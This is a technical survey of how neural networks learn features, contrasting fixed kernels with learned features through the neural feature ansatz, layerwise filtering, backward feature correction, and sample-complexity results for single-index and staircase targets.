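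The inequality is proven, but the estimates in the table rely on heuristics. Rubin and colleagues add that the bound can become uninformative under mean-field scaling or when κ is close to zero, because networks can then fit the training set without learning the target. Greenspan and colleagues suggest that if features become relevant only above some amount of data, interpretability tools that assume stable features may fail with less data.

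### Finding the kernel from gradients

A more direct approach is to find out which input directions the trained function responds to and build a kernel from them. The average gradient outer product of a function f is

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the input, not the weights. If f(x) = x₁x₂ and the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0). For a large sample, G then has 1 in its first two diagonal entries and about 0 everywhere else, so it identifies the two coordinates that matter.

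Radhakrishnan and co-authors proposed the neural feature ansatz, the conjecture that a trained layer's weights W satisfy WᵀW ∝ G, or a power of G, where the gradients in G are taken with respect to that layer's inputs. WᵀW determines how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of its input. They reported high correlations between the two matrices in trained networks. Simon and colleagues list the ansatz among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, alongside neural scaling laws.

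Radhakrishnan and co-authors also turned the idea into an algorithm without a neural network, the recursive feature machine. It uses a kernel such as

k(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))),

and starts with M equal to the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The algorithm fits kernel regression, calculates G for the fitted function, replaces M with G, and repeats. If the entry of M for an irrelevant coordinate falls from 1 to 0.01, two inputs that differ by 1 in that coordinate alone go from a similarity of 0.37 to 0.90. The next fit can then pool examples that the first one treated as different.

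Radhakrishnan and co-authors reported strong results on tabular benchmarks. Lauditi and colleagues note that such algorithms improve on their starting kernel and can reproduce grokking, in which test performance improves long after a model has fitted its training data. However, the basic algorithm cannot form an intermediate quantity such as q, because M only reweights directions of the raw input.

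The ansatz does not follow from the training equations, but a related formula does. Suppose a layer computes Wh from its inputs h, and training with weight decay λ has converged. Setting the total gradient for W to zero and multiplying by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = (1/λn) Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(hᵢ)hᵢᵀ,

where eᵢ is the remaining error on example i under squared loss. This formula pairs each gradient with the layer's input, whereas the ansatz pairs it with itself. The two can agree in simple cases, such as a single linear neuron, but nothing guarantees it in general. In 2025, Boix-Adserà and co-authors published this relation as the Features at Convergence Theorem and used it in place of the ansatz in a new version of the recursive feature machine.

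### Random weights with learned covariances

Rainbow networks, which Guth and co-authors introduced, apply the idea of a learned kernel to every layer. In a Gaussian rainbow network, each neuron's incoming weights are random, as in a random-feature model, but they have a covariance matrix C that training has shaped. For a wide layer with inputs z and z′, the kernel is

k(z, z′) = average of φ(w·z)φ(w·z′) over w drawn from N(0, C).

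If C is the identity matrix, this is the kernel that Neal's limit gives for one hidden layer. If C is large in a few directions and nearly zero in the rest, most differences between inputs have little effect on the layer's output.

C plays the same role, up to a constant, as WᵀW in the ansatz, which is a conjecture about which C training produces. The rainbow model is instead a conjecture that only C matters. Two networks trained from different random starts can have hidden layers that are rotated versions of each other, so the model first rotates each layer's covariance to match the layer before it.

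The model predicts that replacing trained weights with new random ones that have the same covariances will reduce performance only slightly. Guth and co-authors found that networks sampled in this way could classify images about as well as the trained convolutional networks they came from. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between matrices because the sampling discards everything about the weights except their covariances, but the result does not explain how training produces those covariances.

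### Is the dispute only about words?

Critics can object, largely correctly, that a kernel shaped by the data is just feature learning under another name. If the hidden layers of any trained network are frozen, its output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, and training that last set of weights is a kernel method. Calling a network a "kernel machine" is therefore not very informative without specifying when the kernel was chosen. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) contrast their task-adaptive kernels, one per layer, with a single kernel "chosen before seeing the labels".

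The timing affects how much data a method needs. The earlier limit on kernel methods assumes that the kernel has no special relation to the target. If t is the cubic target x₁³ − 3x₁, a method with the kernel t(x)t(x′) can learn it from one noise-free example instead of about d³, unless t is zero at that example. This does not contradict the theorem, because someone had to know t to write down the kernel. A fair comparison must therefore count the labels a network used to find its kernel.

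Researchers also disagree about how much a kernel captures. Suppose 10 neurons out of 1,000 respond to a feature with strength 10, or all 1,000 respond to it with strength 1. If the neurons are linear, both arrangements add the same amount to the layer's kernel, since 10 × 10² = 1,000 × 1². Kernel regression would give the same predictions for both, but an interpretability researcher would find a small group of specialized neurons in the first network and a weak signal spread across the whole layer in the second.

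## The view that depth builds features in stages

Theorists have proposed explicit mechanisms by which a network could find an intermediate quantity, such as q in the q² example above, and build on it. They disagree about whether a layer can finish learning before the next one starts or later layers have to correct earlier ones.

### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Dandi and colleagues replace gradient descent with a simpler procedure, Neural Low-Degree Filtering, which builds a network one layer at a time. Write z(x) for the current list of features, which at first is just the input, and shift the labels so that they average zero. The procedure starts each layer by computing the label-weighted moment matrix

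C = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ z(xᵢ)z(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Each entry of C is the average, over n training examples, of the label y times the product of two entries of the feature vector z. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀCv is the average of y(v·z)². The eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value are therefore the directions v for which (v·z)² correlates most strongly with the label. The procedure keeps a chosen number of these, along with the average of yz, which captures any linear correlation. It then projects the features onto the directions it kept, multiplies the result by a random matrix and applies a nonlinear function φ. This random lift gives the next layer a rich set of features to search. After the last layer, a linear fit produces the output.

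Suppose the input has 100 independent standard Gaussian coordinates and the label is x₁x₂. The entry of C for coordinates 1 and 2 is the average of x₁²x₂², which is 1. Every other entry is zero because it averages a product containing an odd power of some coordinate. C therefore has only two nonzero eigenvalues, 1 and −1, and projecting the input onto their eigenvectors gives g₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and g₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, respectively. The label equals (g₁² − g₂²)/2, so the next layer doesn't need the other 98 coordinates. Unlike a recursive feature machine, the procedure finds the relevant coordinates without first fitting a function.

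The link to gradient descent comes from networks with tiny starting weights. Their output is negligible at first, so the remaining error is simply the label. Expanding the gradient in powers of a neuron's incoming weights w gives, for each training step,

change in w ≈ ηa(c₀u + c₁Cw),

where η is the learning rate, u is the average of yz, and a is a random number that measures how the neuron affects the output. The constants c₀ and c₁ are the first and second derivatives of φ at zero. Repeated multiplication by C amplifies the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Since a is positive for some neurons and negative for others, large negative eigenvalues matter as much as large positive ones. The random lift imitates the different mixtures of these directions that neurons inherit from their starting weights.

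### When a feature rises above the noise

With a limited number of examples, sampling noise gives C nonzero eigenvalues even in directions unrelated to the label. For the label x₁x₂ and 10,000 examples, the noise eigenvalues reach about 0.2, so the signal eigenvalues at 1 and −1 stand out. With 100 examples, the noise eigenvalues exceed 1 and hide the signal.

Dandi and colleagues derive a general threshold. If ρ is the absolute value of a feature's true eigenvalue, the feature becomes learnable at roughly

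n ≈ (r/ρ)² D(r), where D(r) = Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + r).

The λⱼ are the variances of the current features along their main directions, after removing the features already found. The number r maximizes r√D(r) among values no larger than the largest λⱼ. D(r) is roughly the number of directions with variance above r, in which noise could be mistaken for a feature.

In the example, all 100 variances are 1, so r = 1 and D(r) = 50. The formula gives 50 examples for ρ = 1 and 5,000 for ρ = 0.1. Because the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, the ratio is more reliable than either number. A feature with a tenth of the correlation needs a hundred times as many examples, which could explain why new features appear abruptly, one after another, as a data set grows.

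### Building a second stage

If the label is x₁x₂x₃x₄, the moment matrix over the raw coordinates is zero, because multiplying the label by any two coordinates leaves at least two others with odd powers, and the product averages to zero. So a single filtering step cannot learn anything from these labels.

Dandi and colleagues begin a solvable model with a wide, untrained nonlinear layer, which can supply products of pairs of coordinates. In the moment matrix over these products, the entry for x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ is the average of x₁²x₂²x₃²x₄², which is 1. The entries for x₁x₃ with x₂x₄ and for x₁x₄ with x₂x₃ are also 1, and all the others are zero except the mirror images of these three. Each pairing contributes two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. For x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, these are (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄)/√2 and (x₁x₂ − x₃x₄)/√2.

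The three pairings fit the data equally well. The data show that coordinates 1 to 4 matter, but not whether the task's designer meant (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) or another grouping. The next layer can compute the label from any of them, so an interpretability researcher who found x₁x₃ inside such a network would not have found a mistake. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, describe the same ambiguity, in which shifting weight from one pairing to another leaves the polynomial unchanged.

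An extra term in the label can single out one pair of inputs as a feature. If the label is x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, its average product with x₁x₂ is 1, and its average product with every other pair is zero.

The earlier q² target is an ideal case for the procedure. Let q = (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉₉x₁₀₀)/√50 and the label be q² − 1. In the moment matrix over squares and products of coordinates, scaled to unit variance, the direction of q has an eigenvalue of 2.12, and no other eigenvalue exceeds 0.12. The leading eigenvector is therefore q, so the procedure finds it without searching the far more numerous degree-four patterns.

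Dandi and colleagues call the underlying principle low-degree compositionality. Depth helps when each intermediate feature has a simple statistical link to the label, measured in terms of the features the network already has. A target can be a regular hierarchy and still lack these links. For example, a network could compute the product of eight coordinates by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying pairs of results, then multiplying the last two. But the moment matrices over single coordinates and over products of pairs are both zero, so the procedure could detect neither of the first two stages. A matrix over products of four would reveal the structure, but 100 coordinates have about 3.9 million such products.

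Dandi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that gradient descent can sometimes get around it by reusing examples, which in effect transforms the labels. With Gaussian inputs, weighting the matrix over single coordinates by y² − 1 instead of y gives each of the eight relevant coordinates an eigenvalue of 2 and every other coordinate an eigenvalue of 0. If the inputs are all +1 or −1, however, y² − 1 is always 0, so this transformation can't identify the relevant coordinates.

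### Tests on photographs

Dandi and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, merging the ten classes into animals and vehicles. In three-layer fully connected networks, it had consistently lower test error than either linear regression on the pixels or three layers of random features, so using the labels to select directions helps. The comparison does not show how much the second layer gains from building on the first, which is the benefit claimed specifically for hierarchical learning.

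Test error was often lowest at an intermediate number of retained directions, because keeping too few discards useful signal and keeping too many lets in noise. With more training data, the best number increased or stayed the same, as the threshold predicts.

Dandi and colleagues also trained networks of similar size by gradient descent on 100 to 50,000 images. With little data, or early in training, filtering matched or beat gradient descent, but longer training gave lower error. Training all layers together overtook filtering with less data and in less time than layerwise training did. They present the procedure as a way to understand training and do not claim that it competes with gradient descent.

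To compare the features themselves, they measured how much the eight main directions of each layer's weights overlapped with the features that filtering selects. When they trained a four-layer network one layer at a time, the overlap rose in steps, one layer after another. The training schedule partly guarantees these steps, because only one layer could change at a time. When they trained all the layers together, the overlap no longer rose in clean steps.

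The most direct test of the threshold used eigenvectors from all 60,000 images as a reference. Dandi and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 random subsets of each size and measured how closely each eigenvector matched its reference. In fully connected networks, the matches rose sharply near the predicted sample sizes. However, the predictions used eigenvalues from the full data set, so someone with only a small sample could not have made them. For convolutional networks, the researchers sorted both the measured matches and the predicted thresholds before comparing them. Sorting guarantees that the orders agree, so only the agreement in scale is evidence. The researchers describe the bound as "qualitative and not tight". Both experiments also concern features selected by filtering rather than learned by gradient descent.

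The selected features look like those of trained image networks. Applied to raw pixels, the convolutional version produced a colour-sensitive filter and several edge detectors. One feature responded to edges in general at first, but only to more structured patterns in deeper layers. On photographs of faces with labels for high cheekbones, the pixels that most affected the selected features became more concentrated around the cheekbones with depth. The method did not use gradient descent, so simple correlations with the labels can account for at least part of this progression.

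### Tiny weights, early training and separate layers

The derivation from gradient descent assumes that all weights start close to zero and that each layer's weights start much smaller than those of the layer before it, which is not how ordinary networks start. Under the assumed conditions, neurons and layers do not influence one another, and the higher terms of the expansion are negligible.

Dandi and colleagues give a second argument that does not rely on the separation between layers. A gradient averages over many examples, and complicated interactions mostly cancel in the average. If the current features have m effective degrees of freedom, a random starting direction has a squared overlap of about 1/mᵏ with any particular pattern of degree k. For m = 100, this is 1/100 for the term containing C, which has degree 1, and 1/10,000 for the degree-2 term. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding overlaps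 with the labels did shrink as the degree rose, in the input and in all three layers.

The second argument also fits ReLU networks better. In the first, the constant c₁ is the second derivative of φ at zero, which does not exist for ReLU and is zero for tanh. The second uses an average over the data instead of a derivative at a point. It is still a heuristic that leaves out the network's output and treats the signal from later layers as constant.

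These simplifications are plausible only early in training. The theorem covers a period when a layer's weights stay close to their starting size α, and the term containing C moves them by at most about α², which is 1% of their starting size when α = 0.01. The theorem therefore identifies directions in which gradient descent first pushes the weights, but it doesn't prove that training later keeps a few eigenvectors and discards the rest. Dandi and colleagues expect the preference for large eigenvalues to persist under other conditions, and their comparisons with gradient descent support this for the early and middle parts of training.

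The assumption of separate layers is harder to defend. In filtering, a layer's features stay fixed once selected, whereas ordinary training keeps adjusting every layer. Dandi and colleagues say their theory does not yet explain how later layers correct earlier ones.

### When one layer at a time is enough

On some tasks, no correction is necessary. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, give three conditions under which a network can learn a hierarchical target by training each layer once and then freezing it:

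- The output must correlate with the lower-level parts of the target. Otherwise the early layers have nothing to learn from before the later layers have been trained.
- The signal must be clean, meaning that an early layer trained on the labels will not distort its features to fit the higher-level parts.
- The lower-level features must be weakly identifiable. An early layer that fits its part of the target must also end up with features that later layers can reuse.

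The product of eight coordinates fails the first condition for layers that can detect only the correlations in these moment matrices. The third condition is weaker than it may sound, because a network often does not need the particular features the designer had in mind. For the label x₁x₂x₃x₄, any of the three ways to pair the coordinates works.

The choice sometimes matters, as in an example from Allen-Zhu and Li. Suppose the network first learns the sum x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ from the labels, but the next layer needs the two terms separately. Two neurons could fit the sum exactly by computing (x₁² + 2x₂²)²/5 and (2x₁² − x₂²)²/5, but the next layer then couldn't build the rest of the target from them with quadratic functions. Three or more neurons with different random mixtures of x₁² and x₂² avoid this, because weighted sums of their outputs can recover x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ individually. The extra width gives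 later layers more features to combine, even though the current layer can fit the labels without it.

The second condition depends on the learner as well as the target, because a designer can limit what each layer can fit. Ren and colleagues show that all three conditions hold for random hierarchy models, a family of tree-structured grammars, and prove that layerwise training learns these grammars. They present the conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and cite Allen-Zhu and Li for a case where hierarchical learning succeeds without a clean signal.

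### Backward feature correction

Allen-Zhu and Li study deep networks whose neurons square their inputs. They illustrate the problem of an unclean signal with the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

Ideally, an early layer would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ and a later one would use it to build the last term. But the early layer can only produce polynomials of degree four, and when it trains alone it also fits as much of the last term as it can, so it might learn (x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴ instead. If training then freezes this layer, every later layer has to build on a feature that wrongly includes x₃.

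Training the layers together can remove the contamination. Suppose the higher-level term has strength α = 0.1 and the early feature starts with an error of about 0.1. A later layer built on this feature reproduces the higher-level term with an error of about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Only this error is left to distort the early feature, so the feature's own error can fall to about 0.01. The later layer can then fit the higher-level term more accurately, and the cycle repeats. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process backward feature correction.

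Allen-Zhu and Li prove that it works for certain targets made of nested quadratic functions, when each level contributes much less to the output than the level below. If four successive levels have strengths 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the error in the first level's features is about 0.1 after only that level is trained, about 0.01 after the second is trained, and about 0.001 after the third. To justify assuming that contributions shrink, they report that a network with two hidden layers classifies over 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point. They also cite experiments in which hierarchical learning fails without a large gap between the levels' contributions.

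The theorem assumes a setup quite different from ordinary training. The depth must grow more slowly than log log d, which is about 2.6 when the input has a million coordinates. The networks need connections that skip layers. The algorithm, which Ren and colleagues call highly specialized, adds special penalties and introduces the layers in stages.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments use more familiar networks. In one, they trained the first nine convolutional layers of a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They then froze some of those layers and trained the rest of the network:

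| Layers kept frozen | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | 69.8% |
| 1–7 | 72.3% |
| 1–5 | 76.2% |
| 1–3 | 78.6% |
| 1 only | 79.9% |
| None (all layers trained together) | 79.3% |

Recovering full accuracy required retraining eight of the nine layers, but their weights changed only slightly. For every number of initial layers tested, the weights before and after correction had an average correlation above 0.92. The corresponding correlation with the random starting weights was at most 0.13, so these layers had moved far from their initial state. The small corrections to features already learned raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

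This is strong evidence that freezing early layers too soon hurts image networks, but weaker evidence for the proposed cause. The first nine layers were trained to support a shallow classifier, so their features might suit a deep network poorly even if no higher-level signal had distorted them.

The experiments do not rule out learning in stages. When Allen-Zhu and Li added layers one after another but let the earlier ones keep training, the networks did about as well as when all layers trained from the start. They also cite work in which layerwise training improves when each layer is trained with several temporary layers above it. By their definition this counts as hierarchical learning, because the temporary layers can fit the more complex signals while the layer below is still learning.

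## How much data learned features save in two-layer networks

A fixed rotation-invariant kernel needs about dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree k, even if the polynomial depends on only one direction in the d-dimensional input. A network whose features change can turn its neurons towards that direction, and theorists have proved how much data this saves for several families of targets. Most of the proofs concern networks with one hidden layer, called two-layer networks because they have two layers of weights. The saving depends on how clearly the labels reveal the relevant directions when training starts, and on whether training uses each example once or repeatedly.

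### Finding one hidden direction

In a single-index model, the label is y = g(z) with z = θ·x, where θ is a hidden direction of length 1 and g is a function of one variable. The inputs x usually have d independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. Once a learner has found θ, it only has to fit a curve through the points (z, y). If g is a cubic, that means fitting four coefficients, however large d is. A fixed kernel cannot split the problem into finding θ and then fitting g.

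Finding θ is the hard part. Let m = w·θ be the overlap between θ and a neuron's incoming weights w, with w scaled to length 1. At a random start, m is about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 when d is 1,000. How quickly gradient descent can increase such a small overlap depends on g, in a way that can be described with Hermite polynomials. The polynomials of degree 1 to 4 are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3, and the average product of any two different ones is zero when z is a standard Gaussian.

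The information exponent p of a target is the lowest degree of Hermite polynomial whose average product with the label is nonzero. For z³, p = 1 because the average of z³ × z is 3. For z³ − 3z, p = 3 because subtracting 3z removes the correlation with z. Near m = 0, the average loss falls in proportion to mᵖ, so the pull towards θ is proportional to m^(p−1). When p = 1, the pull does not depend on m, but when p = 3 and m = 0.03, the factor m^(p−1) is about 0.001.

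Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how many examples the search needs in one-pass training, where every step uses a new example. Suppose that p = 3 and d = 1,000, and that each step moves the weights by δ/d times a gradient of length about √d. The useful part of the step raises m by about δm²/d. The rest is noise, which shrinks m by a fraction of about δ²/2d when the algorithm rescales the weights to length 1. The useful part outweighs this shrinkage only if δ is not much larger than m, which is about 0.03. Each step then increases m by about one part in a million, so the search takes about a million examples, or d².

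Ben Arous and colleagues prove that one-pass training needs about d examples for p = 1, d log d for p = 2 and d^(p−1) for larger p, up to further logarithmic factors. Once the overlap is no longer small, training needs only about d more examples to find θ almost exactly. In the example with p = 3, the initial search for this overlap therefore uses about 99.9% of the data.

If the target contains a quadratic signal, one large gradient step can replace the slow search. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, consider polynomials of degree k that depend on r directions. They subtract the best linear fit from the labels, take one gradient step on the hidden weights of a ReLU network using all the training data, and train only the output weights after that. The step roughly multiplies each neuron's starting weights by the target's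 average Hessian (the matrix of its average second derivatives), which turns any starting weights into a combination of the relevant directions. For Gaussian inputs and labels that average zero, this matrix is the label-weighted moment matrix of Neural Low-Degree Filtering.

This method needs at most about d²r + drᵏ examples. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and k = 5, that is about 2 million, compared with 10¹⁵ for a fixed kernel. The learned features can then be reused for a new target of the same degree that depends on the same two directions, which takes only about rᵏ = 32 further examples whatever the input dimension, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. However, the theorem requires the average Hessian to cover all r directions. The second derivative of z³ − 3z is 6z, which averages to zero, so the method finds no directions for this target.

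### Learning from the same examples twice

With squared error, gradient steps on fresh examples depend on the target only through averages of y times some function of x. Damian and colleagues prove that learners given only noisy versions of such averages cannot efficiently learn certain single-index polynomials of degree k unless the noise is below about d^(−k/4). Averaging over about d^(k/2) examples reduces sampling noise to that level. They caution that this conversion from noise level to number of examples is heuristic, because the theorem allows adversarial noise, while sampling noise is random.

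For the label z³ − 3z in 1,000 dimensions, this limit is about 32,000 examples. But such averages don't use all the information in the labels. A label above 2 can only come from a z above 2, so a learner can average only the inputs with such labels. About 230 out of 10,000 examples have labels above 2. The average of their inputs has a component of 2.4 along θ and random noise of length 2.1, so its overlap with θ is about 0.75.

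Gradient descent can transform labels in a similar way if it uses an example twice. Suppose a neuron's weights start at zero. The first step on an example (x, y) sets them to a multiple of yx, so the neuron's input on the same example becomes cy for some constant c. The gradient at the second step then contains yφ′(cy)x instead of yx. If φ′ has a quadratic term, this includes a multiple of y³x. For the label z³ − 3z, the average of yz is zero but the average of y³z is 324, so the second step points towards θ. If the second step used a fresh example, the neuron's input would not contain that example's own label.

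In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) tested this with one ReLU neuron, 5,000 input dimensions and batches of 15,000 examples. When the label was z³ − 3z, two steps on the same batch gave the neuron's weights a clear overlap with θ, while steps on fresh batches gave none. When the label was the fourth Hermite polynomial, neither method made progress in a few steps. That polynomial is even, so θ and −θ produce the same labels and no function of the label can correlate with z.

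*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent p* as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. For a polynomial g, p* is 2 if g is even and 1 otherwise, so it is 1 for z³ − 3z, whose information exponent is 3.

An early overlap does not guarantee accurate predictions. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, prove the stronger result that a two-layer network with reused batches can learn any single-index polynomial to low test error from about d examples, times a power of log d. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the methods compare as follows for z³ − 3z:

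| Method | Scaling | Examples for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation-invariant kernel | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| One-pass gradient descent | d² | 1,000,000 |
| Limit for methods that use only correlations with the label | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Gradient descent with reused examples | d | 1,000 |

The omitted factors could raise the figure in the last row considerably. The table still shows a genuine separation, because the first row is a lower bound for kernels and the last row is an upper bound for a network. Bai and Lee's earlier comparison was between two upper bounds.

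Transforming the labels does not help with every target. If y = z²exp(−z²), almost every possible label comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Weighted by their probabilities given the label, these values average exactly 1, the same as z² averages over all inputs. No function of the label therefore correlates with z² − 1, and the generative exponent is 4. Damian and colleagues (2024) show that two broad classes of efficient algorithms need about d^(p*/2) examples, and that a specialized algorithm reaches this limit. In 1,000 dimensions, that algorithm needs about a million examples for this target, while the network guarantee of Lee and colleagues requires about d^(p*−1), or a billion. About d examples contain enough information to find the direction by exhaustive search, but that search takes too much computation.

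### How many examples per dimension

Scaling laws such as "about d" leave out constants, which can matter in practice. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) calculate the constant for some two-layer networks on tasks such as phase retrieval, where y = z². The best known efficient method for this task transforms the labels and takes the leading eigenvector of a label-weighted moment matrix. It begins to find θ at 0.5 examples per input dimension. According to their theory, a single neuron with a smooth version of ReLU needs about 6.0 examples per dimension from a random start, and simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions agree. In 1,000 dimensions, that is about 500 examples for the best known method and 6,000 for the neuron. A fixed kernel would have to distinguish among about 500,000 quadratic patterns.

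The neuron needs more data than the best method because of how gradient descent finds θ. Gradient descent first moves to a region where the gradient is small, without learning anything about θ. It can then escape only along a direction in which the loss curves downwards, and no such direction overlaps with θ until the number of examples passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the loss, the activation function and the starting weights. When the neuron started from the best method's estimate, it needed only about a fifth as many examples.

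This also explains a form of grokking. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its starting value. Later the neuron aligned with θ, and the gap between the two losses closed. The theory predicts that this delay grows as the number of examples falls toward the threshold.

Some of a target's relevant directions can be easier to find than others. If the target treats z₁ and z₂ alike, a network can usually find the direction of z₁ + z₂ within a few steps, but it can find that of z₁ − z₂ only in the second phase. Montanari and Wang prove where the helpful curvature appears after any fixed number of steps. A heuristic argument and simulations support the hypothesis that this determines whether longer training succeeds, but it has not been proved.

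### Staircases and leaps

With several relevant coordinates, learning one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets whose inputs have d coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃.

The learner does not know which three coordinates matter. Abbe and colleagues prove that any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either target reliably for every choice of coordinates. The result covers all kernels chosen in advance, including those that are not rotation-invariant. The earlier counting argument still applies, because 1,000 coordinates have about 166 million products of three, all mutually uncorrelated.

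For a network, the two targets are very different. Suppose a neuron has output weight 1 and hidden weights that start at zero, and the first three derivatives of φ at zero are all 1. With the first target, x₁ correlates with the label, so its weight grows as t early in training. The neuron's response then depends on x₁, which turns the term x₁x₂ into a signal for x₂, and the weight of x₂ grows as t²/2. These two weights together make x₃ detectable, and its weight grows as t⁴/8. At t = 0.5, the three weights are about 0.5, 0.125 and 0.008.

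When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all three start at zero, they stay at zero. If they start at about 1/√d, the initial growth rate is about 1/d, or 0.001 in 1,000 dimensions, compared with 1 for the weight of x₁ in the first target.

A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. Abbe and colleagues show that two-layer networks with mean-field scaling and one-pass training can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target has this property. The property is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. One exception is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this target unchanged, so in the limit of large d a neuron's weights on x₁ and x₂ stay equal, as do those on x₃ and x₄. The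 network then cannot learn that x₃ is multiplied by x₁ and not by x₂.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extends this idea to targets with larger gaps. The leap of a target is the largest number of new coordinates that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase above, 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ and 3 for x₁x₂x₃. For Gaussian inputs, the count uses the degrees of Hermite polynomials, so z³ − 3z has a leap of 3, the same as its information exponent.

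Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass training needs about d examples for leaps of 1 or 2, and d^(L−1) for a larger leap L, up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, learning a product of six coordinates in 1,000 dimensions would take about 10¹⁵ examples. Adding the product of the first three of those coordinates to the label makes the formula longer but reduces the leap from 6 to 3, which would lower the requirement to about a million examples.

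Their simulation used 100 dimensions and a target whose four terms contain 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The loss fell in drops separated by plateaus as the network learned the terms in order. Staircase targets also pass the earlier removal test for hierarchical learning, even when the network has one hidden layer, because the network takes far longer to find x₃ when the terms x₁ and x₁x₂ are removed.

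The conjecture has only a partial proof, for two-layer networks, Gaussian inputs and a particular class of targets. Abbe and colleagues show the sequence of plateaus and drops only when the leaps grow in size during training. They also conjectured that, for a leap L above 2, reusing data could reduce the number of examples needed, but not below d^(L/2). Dandi, Troiani and colleagues disproved this with the target z³ − 3z, which has a leap of 3 but whose direction a network can find in two steps on about d examples.

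Reuse does not remove every leap, however. A single product of ±1 coordinates has only two possible labels, so no transformation of the labels helps, just as y² − 1 did not help with the earlier product of eight.

### Inputs that suit a kernel

In all of these separations, the input distribution doesn't indicate which directions matter. Gaussian inputs with equal variance have the same distribution in every direction, and independent ±1 coordinates are interchangeable. If the inputs vary most along the directions that determine the label, a fixed kernel already gives those directions more weight, so the network has a smaller advantage.

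A small change in the input distribution can greatly change how many examples a kernel needs. One case is learning the label z³ − 3z, where z is x₁ rescaled to variance 1, using the kernel exp(x·x′/d) on 1,000 Gaussian coordinates. The weight that the kernel gives to this pattern is proportional to the cube of the variance of x₁. Ignoring constants, the kernel needs about a billion examples when every coordinate has variance 1. If the variance of x₁ alone rises to 10, it needs about a million, and at 100 it needs about a thousand. At 100, the gap between the kernel and the network has largely disappeared, although x₁ still accounts for only 9% of the total variance. Raising the variance of a different coordinate instead does not reduce the number of examples the kernel needs.

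Real data often vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) cites estimates that images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, have an intrinsic dimension of about 15. If d were 15 instead of 784, the d³ barrier would fall from 482 million examples to 3,375. This calculation is optimistic for kernels, because the images may lie on a curved surface that 15 straight directions don't describe well, and the label may depend on directions in which the images vary little.

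Cornacchia and Massoulié also study a model in which networks benefit from structure in the inputs. A few hidden variables, each +1 or −1, determine the label. The network sees only d coordinates, grouped in clusters, and every coordinate in a cluster is a noisy copy of the same hidden variable. If the number of hidden variables is fixed and the total signal grows in proportion to d, a two-layer network can learn any function of the hidden variables from a number of examples that grows only as a power of log d.

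In simulations, the label was the product of three hidden variables, and each coordinate had a 20% chance of being flipped. The number of examples needed was roughly constant once d was large enough. With independent inputs, learning a product of three coordinates takes far more data as d grows.

This is a large saving compared with learning from unstructured inputs, but Cornacchia and Massoulié do not show that a fixed kernel would do worse on their clustered data. A rough calculation suggests a fixed kernel could also avoid the dependence on d. In their simulated model, x·x′/d averages 0.36 for two inputs with the same three hidden values and 0.12 if one value differs. With 300 coordinates, random variation around these averages is only about 0.05, so a fixed kernel can distinguish inputs that share their hidden values from those that don't. By the earlier formula for kernel regression,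 the kernel exp(x·x′/d) would recover half of the product from about 740 examples and 90% from about 6,600, and neither number grows with d once d is large.

They also trained a small ReLU network on real data, to identify three types of blood cell from gene activity. Its accuracy hardly depended on the number of genes once there were at least 200. But the cell types already form well-separated groups in a standard map of the data, so here too a fixed kernel might have done well.

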